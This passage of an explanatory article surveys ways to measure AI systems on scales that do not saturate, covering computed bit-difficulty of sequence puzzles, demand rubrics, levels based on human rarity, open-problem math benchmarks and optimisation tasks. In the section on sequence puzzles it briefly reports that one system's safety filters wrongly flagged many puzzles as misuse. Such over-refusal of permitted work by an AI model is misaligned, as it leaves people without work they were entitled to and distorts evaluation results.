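Qwen3-14B then had to continue the sequence with as little help as possible. Without a hint, it returned to "sweet" after the first four tastes. The hint "basic tastes", at 30.8 bits, did not help, but with "5 basic tastes", at 31.6 bits, it answered "umami". It wrote 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits.

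A weak language model can write questions that much stronger systems fail because it starts from the rule and only has to follow it, while a solver is given the sequence and has to infer the rule. In one item, a point moves north, east, south or west depending on the digits of n². Qwen3-14B can follow this rule, but none of the systems tested could infer it from the sequence.

### What twelve systems scored

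Of 151 items, 107 gave consistent sequences, 71 of those were unquestionable, and Qwen3-14B could certify 51 by continuing the sequence itself. Hernández-Orallo gave them to twelve systems, from the small OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each system had three attempts at each item and had to get the next five terms right.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Accuracy, all twelve systems | Accuracy, six strongest |
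|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Difficulty and success correlated at −0.79, with a 95% range of −0.87 to −0.67. A system's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted curve crosses 50%, which is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol. Abilities correlated at 0.76 with the Epoch index across the ten systems that have both scores. Each ability depends only on the system's own answers, so a new system cannot reorder the others.

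According to its fitted curve, GPT-5.6 Sol should solve fewer than a third of items above 190 bits. The hardest item is at 380 bits, which leaves a range of 190 bits for measuring stronger systems. This range contains ten items, including five that none of the twelve systems ever solved, so stronger systems have room to score higher. But ten items are too few for a precise score. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. Only four items lie above 250 bits, so a much stronger system's score would be very imprecise.

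Hernández-Orallo estimates that producing 100 consistent items takes about $140 in Gemini fees and, including the evaluation, five and a half days on one graphics processor. Even if only half of them pass the later checks, adding items this way would cost a tiny fraction of what METR would have to pay people for timed attempts at long tasks.

### How far to trust the computed value

An item's computed difficulty is an upper bound, because someone may later find a description that takes fewer bits. The values for two items, 237 and 242 bits, are clearly too high, since the six strongest systems solved them on 78% and 61% of attempts. Both descriptions had to spell out whole lists for Qwen3-14B, such as the building materials of the three little pigs. Further searching has already lowered both values. If evaluators repeat the search with a larger budget in 2028, the computed difficulty of more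 items will fall, and the abilities based on them will probably fall too. But evaluators could recalculate old systems' abilities from their stored answers, without running those systems again.

The check that each item has a single defensible answer also missed some rival answers. One item includes the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, but keeps only the last digit of each. The five visible terms are all below 10, so a sensible solver continues with 8, 13 and 21, and gets it wrong. Another item looks like the beginning of "Mary had a little lamb". Hernández-Orallo found three such items among the 51, partly because the systems all gave the same "wrong" answer. Removing them strengthens the correlation to −0.84. That warning sign of a shared answer would be hard to spot for items that every system fails.

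Kt can also greatly underestimate difficulty. A rule that scrambles its input, as cryptographic functions do, can be short and quick to run but practically impossible to infer. Qwen3-14B cannot carry out such a calculation in its own text, so it cannot certify these items. A stronger reference machine might certify them, and the test would then need another way to exclude them.

The choice of reference machine affects the range of the scale more than the order of the systems:

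| Reference machine | Items certified | Hardest item in bits | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 190 | −0.53 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | 187 | −0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 380 | −0.79 |

The three machines rank the twelve systems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.92. Abilities measured with Qwen3-8B are about 1.46 times those measured with Qwen3-14B, much as a length in feet is a fixed multiple of the length in metres. This supports the claim of a ratio scale, but the evidence comes from only three machines, two of them from the same family.

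All ten of the hardest items depend on Qwen3-14B alone. That model also failed to certify any of the seven consistent items with seven or more transformations, so in practice the scale ends where the reference machine can no longer follow the rules. Going higher would take a stronger machine with a different unit, and Hernández-Orallo expects to need a "staircase" of such machines. Evaluators could link two steps by measuring the difficulty of the same items on both machines. This has an advantage over linking ordinary tests, because both machines can be open language models that anyone can store, whereas developers eventually withdraw the commercial systems that took older tests.

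Including running time in Levin's formula has made little difference so far. The correlation is −0.79 with it and −0.78 without it, because even the longest permitted run, 12,000 tokens, adds less than 14 bits. Counting the characters in the full description with the lowest complexity gives −0.70. Levin's formula therefore predicts difficulty somewhat better than a character count, but with 51 items the gap is uncertain.

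It is also unclear how much sequence puzzles reveal about other skills. The correlation with the Epoch index comes from ten systems that differ widely in strength, which makes a correlation easier to find. One of the ten scores is hard to interpret because Claude Fable 5.1's safety filters wrongly flagged many puzzles as misuse, and another system answered only about two-fifths of its items. Hernández-Orallo sees sequences as a first step and suggests small games next, where difficulty would depend on the length of the shortest description of a winning strategy. Nobody has yet computed the difficulty of fixing a software bug or writing a legal argument this way, and it isn't clear how anyone could without a rule that generates the correct answer.

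### Difficulty by the number of people who succeed

Human performance can provide a scale for a much wider range of tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics that describe what an item demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other people's beliefs. A language model assigns each item a level from 0 to "5+" on every rubric. The resulting battery, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), contains 16,108 items from 63 tasks.

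An item can demand much more on one rubric than on another. A puzzle about what follows from "all A are B, some B are C" might be at level 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people. For each rubric, the researchers plot a system's success against the level of demand and read off its ability. A system with ability 2 in a skill will probably fail an item that demands level 4 of that skill, however strong its other skills are.

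A separate rubric covers volume, the amount of work in an item. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more skill in arithmetic. Benchmark writers often make items harder by bundling easy steps together, and the volume rubric keeps this extra work from being mistaken for a need for more skill.

Zhou and colleagues describe the scales as non-saturating, and adding systems or easier items does leave the levels unchanged. But the rubrics put everything above level 5 into one category, so somebody will have to write descriptions of levels 6 and 7 once systems reliably solve items in that category. The rubrics also do not guarantee that level 3 in logic is as demanding as level 3 in knowledge.

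Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to fix this by tying each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed:

level = −log_B(share of people who succeed)

With a base B of 10, an item that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and an item that one person in 1,000 can solve is at level 3. The same share of people would then be able to solve items at a given level in every skill, which gives a common unit that readers can easily understand.

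Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers use a language model to estimate how one would perform. In one example, 19% of 15-year-olds in an international test could calculate a man's walking speed from his footprints. The model must estimate the share of all people alive in 2025 who could do so, taking into account schooling, age, illness and forgetting.

To check such estimates, the researchers gave language models one group's results, such as those of younger participants, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who had taken the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, about half the error from using the group's own results unadjusted. On TIMSS, an international school test, the error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS estimates correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted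 group results correlated at 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Neither check tested the much larger extrapolation from test takers to the world population.

Even small errors in estimating the share of people who can solve an item matter at the upper levels. An error of 3 percentage points hardly changes the level of an item that half of all people can solve, but if the true share is 0.1% and the estimate is 3.1%, the item drops from level 3 to level 1.5. About 168,000 British adults took one of the reasoning tests. If they were typical of the world, about 168 of them would solve an item at level 3, and probably none would solve one at level 6.

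The researchers compared the ADeLe levels with their estimates of rarity and found that a single base of 10 does not fit:

| Demand | Fitted base | Fall in the share who succeed over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | 4,900-fold |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | almost none |

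People's success on comprehension items was no rarer at higher levels than at lower ones, and their success on social reasoning items became more common. Romero and colleagues attribute the social reasoning result to a shortage of hard items, which is plausible because their data come mainly from school tests and short puzzles. The table shows that the existing levels are not comparable between skills. It is weaker evidence for any particular base, since the rarity figures are a language model's estimates.

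A scale based on rarity also ends where fewer than one living person would be expected to succeed. With about 8.3 billion people alive, that limit is level 9.9 in base 10. Evaluators could number levels beyond it, but the numbers would have no fixed meaning. With the fitted bases, the scale would end at about level 14 for knowledge and before level 7 for volume.

The reference population also changes over time, as it does for IQ tests. If better schooling raised the share of people who can solve an item from one in 1,000 to one in 500, the item would fall from level 3 to level 2.7 without becoming easier for AI. Keeping the 2025 population as a permanent reference would prevent this.

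### Problems that nobody has solved

Rarity also depends on how much time people have. A theorem that no one could prove in an exam may take a specialist a year, and there are some problems that no mathematician who tried has solved. Epoch AI collects such unsolved problems in a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began with 14 problems in early 2026 and grew to 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians propose problems that people have seriously tried to solve, and an editorial board rates how important a solution would be, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough".

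A program has to be able to check every answer. One problem asks for an equation of degree 23 whose solutions have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as M₂₃. A computer can quickly check whether an equation works, but no known search method could find one. Requiring answers that a program can check excludes most of mathematics, including work that builds new theories. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* acknowledges that AI may be especially good at the kind of problem that remains.

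The benchmark does not give each system a percentage score. Epoch AI retires a problem once someone publishes a solution, because later systems can look it up. In its launch announcement, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the benchmark cannot compare systems. It can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but each success removes a problem that could have been used to compare old systems with new ones. The ceiling is also unknown. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept.

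Failed attempts would be the most useful evidence for a linked record. If a July system failed a problem that an October system solved with the same budget, the two results would help place both systems on one scale. Epoch AI tries each problem four times with new leading systems, but in June it stopped displaying failed attempts, according to its changelog. For a linked record, it would need to keep those results, along with the budgets and software it used.

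Four problems illustrate how hard it has been to keep even a simple list of successes:

| Problem | Rating at the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A question about hypergraphs (generalised networks) | moderately interesting | AI solved it, and Epoch AI later removed it as not notable enough |
| An equation with the symmetries M₂₃ | major advance | people working with AI solved it, and Epoch AI at first credited the people |
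| Deciding whether one crossing change can untie a knot | breakthrough | Epoch AI removed it because its program could not check answers reliably |
| A Hadamard matrix (a special grid of 1s and −1s) of order 668 | – | three people and Claude solved it, and Epoch AI provisionally credited AI |

The hypergraph problem was the first on the benchmark that AI solved. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the mathematician who contributed it had expected a solution to merit publication in a specialist journal, and still planned to publish one. Lowering a problem's rating after AI solves it may be honest, but it makes the record of progress depend on hindsight. Epoch AI had tried to guard against this by listing in advance the reasons it might discount a solution, such as human help or a faulty checking program.

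Credit also became harder to assign. One of the people who solved the M₂₃ problem said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and reclassified several problems.

That month Epoch AI also launched a stricter test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August. The problems are stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and each system has to prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, every system attempts the same problems with the same software and without human help. This allows a fair comparison between systems of the same period. Systems trained after the solutions are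 public will have an advantage that the budget cannot remove.

### The reserve after autumn 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

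Open problems are further from running out than these results suggest. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its system about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results cover about 9% of them, and more than 3,600 had no published result. About 63% of the results are complete solutions and another 27% solve special cases, so the system completely solved about 6% of the list.

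The percentage depends heavily on the list. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and the drop to 9% doesn't mean that its systems got worse. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) argues for a curated set partly for this reason. A spectacular proof shows that AI can solve one important problem, but estimating how often it can do so requires a "denominator", a list that somebody chose before seeing the results.

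Not knowing which problems are hard may matter more than running out of them. Leech and colleagues count results on 90 of the 500 problems that AI ranked most important. That is 18%, about twice the rate for the 4,000. A ranking by importance therefore cannot serve as a scale of difficulty for AI. For the first 14 problems, mathematicians also guessed how long the best-placed expert would need, and their answers ranged from weeks to ten years. Many warned that these guesses might be no better than noise.

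Some unsolved problems are just beyond current systems, some may take decades, and some have no solution. A test needs mostly the first kind, but computed difficulty cannot identify them, because calculating Kt requires a known answer. Evaluators learn which problems were within reach only when a system solves them, and by then those problems are no longer usable.

Each new batch of problems in First Proof (2026), a project run by mathematicians, contains ten that researchers have already solved, with solutions of at most 12 pages. In October, 30 experts graded five systems. ProofCouncil, an academic team's software built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. The entrant based on an open-weight language model, which anyone can download, solved none.

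ProofCouncil and OpenAI's system each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. Each batch has only ten problems, so the gain could easily come from luck or an easier set, and a score of nine leaves little room to measure further improvement. First Proof plans another batch for January 2027. Running an unchanged October system on it would show whether the new problems are harder, if the developer still offers that version.

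### Tasks that a better answer never finishes

Open problems disappear from a test once someone solves them, whereas a solution to an optimisation task only sets a new target. Epoch AI recommends optimisation tasks because they don't have to stop at the human level, and because people will want to save resources even if AI does all the work. It gives three examples. In AlgoTune, AI systems try to make numerical programs run faster. In ALE-Bench, they write programs that search for good solutions to problems with many constraints. In PostTrainBench, they improve other language models through additional training.

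PostTrainBench has a human baseline of 51.1%, which Epoch AI does not treat as a stopping point, but a percentage score has a maximum of 100%. A speed-up has no stated maximum, though every program has a shortest possible running time, which is usually unknown. If the record stops improving, it may have reached that limit, or the systems may be failing to find improvements that are still possible. The flat curves that Ott and colleagues found in benchmark histories were ambiguous in the same way.

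The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible, shows why the choice of units matters. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes in 2024 to under three minutes before *Progress over Points* (2025) turned the contest into a standard environment for AI systems, with checks against cheating. The paper reports a new record that was 3 seconds faster than the old one. That is about 2% of the previous record time, but only 0.1% of the original 45 minutes.

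Ratios are fairer than seconds because every halving counts the same. But equal ratios don't always reflect equal skill, since the first halving may need only well-known tricks while a later one requires a discovery. Comparing results across tasks is harder still, because the choice of average can determine whether two systems look far apart or almost tied. Suppose one system makes a program 100 times faster and leaves another program unchanged. Its ordinary average speed-up is 50.5, its geometric mean is 10, and its harmonic mean, which compares total running times if both programs originally took equally long, is about 2. A second system that doubled the speed of both programs would score 2 on all three.

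Speedrun records also build on each other, because each contestant can start from the previous winner's published code. A 2026 system that saves three seconds is therefore doing a different task from a 2024 system that saved ten minutes. Evaluators could give every system the original code, but newer systems were probably trained on the later improvements.

New optimisation tasks are easier to find than new open problems, because almost any slow program will do. A computer can time the optimised version and check that its output is still correct. Evaluators could write a new set of tasks each year and run several systems on both the old and new sets. Comparing those systems' results would show how a doubling of speed on one set compares with a doubling on the other, at least for the kinds of program that both sets contain.
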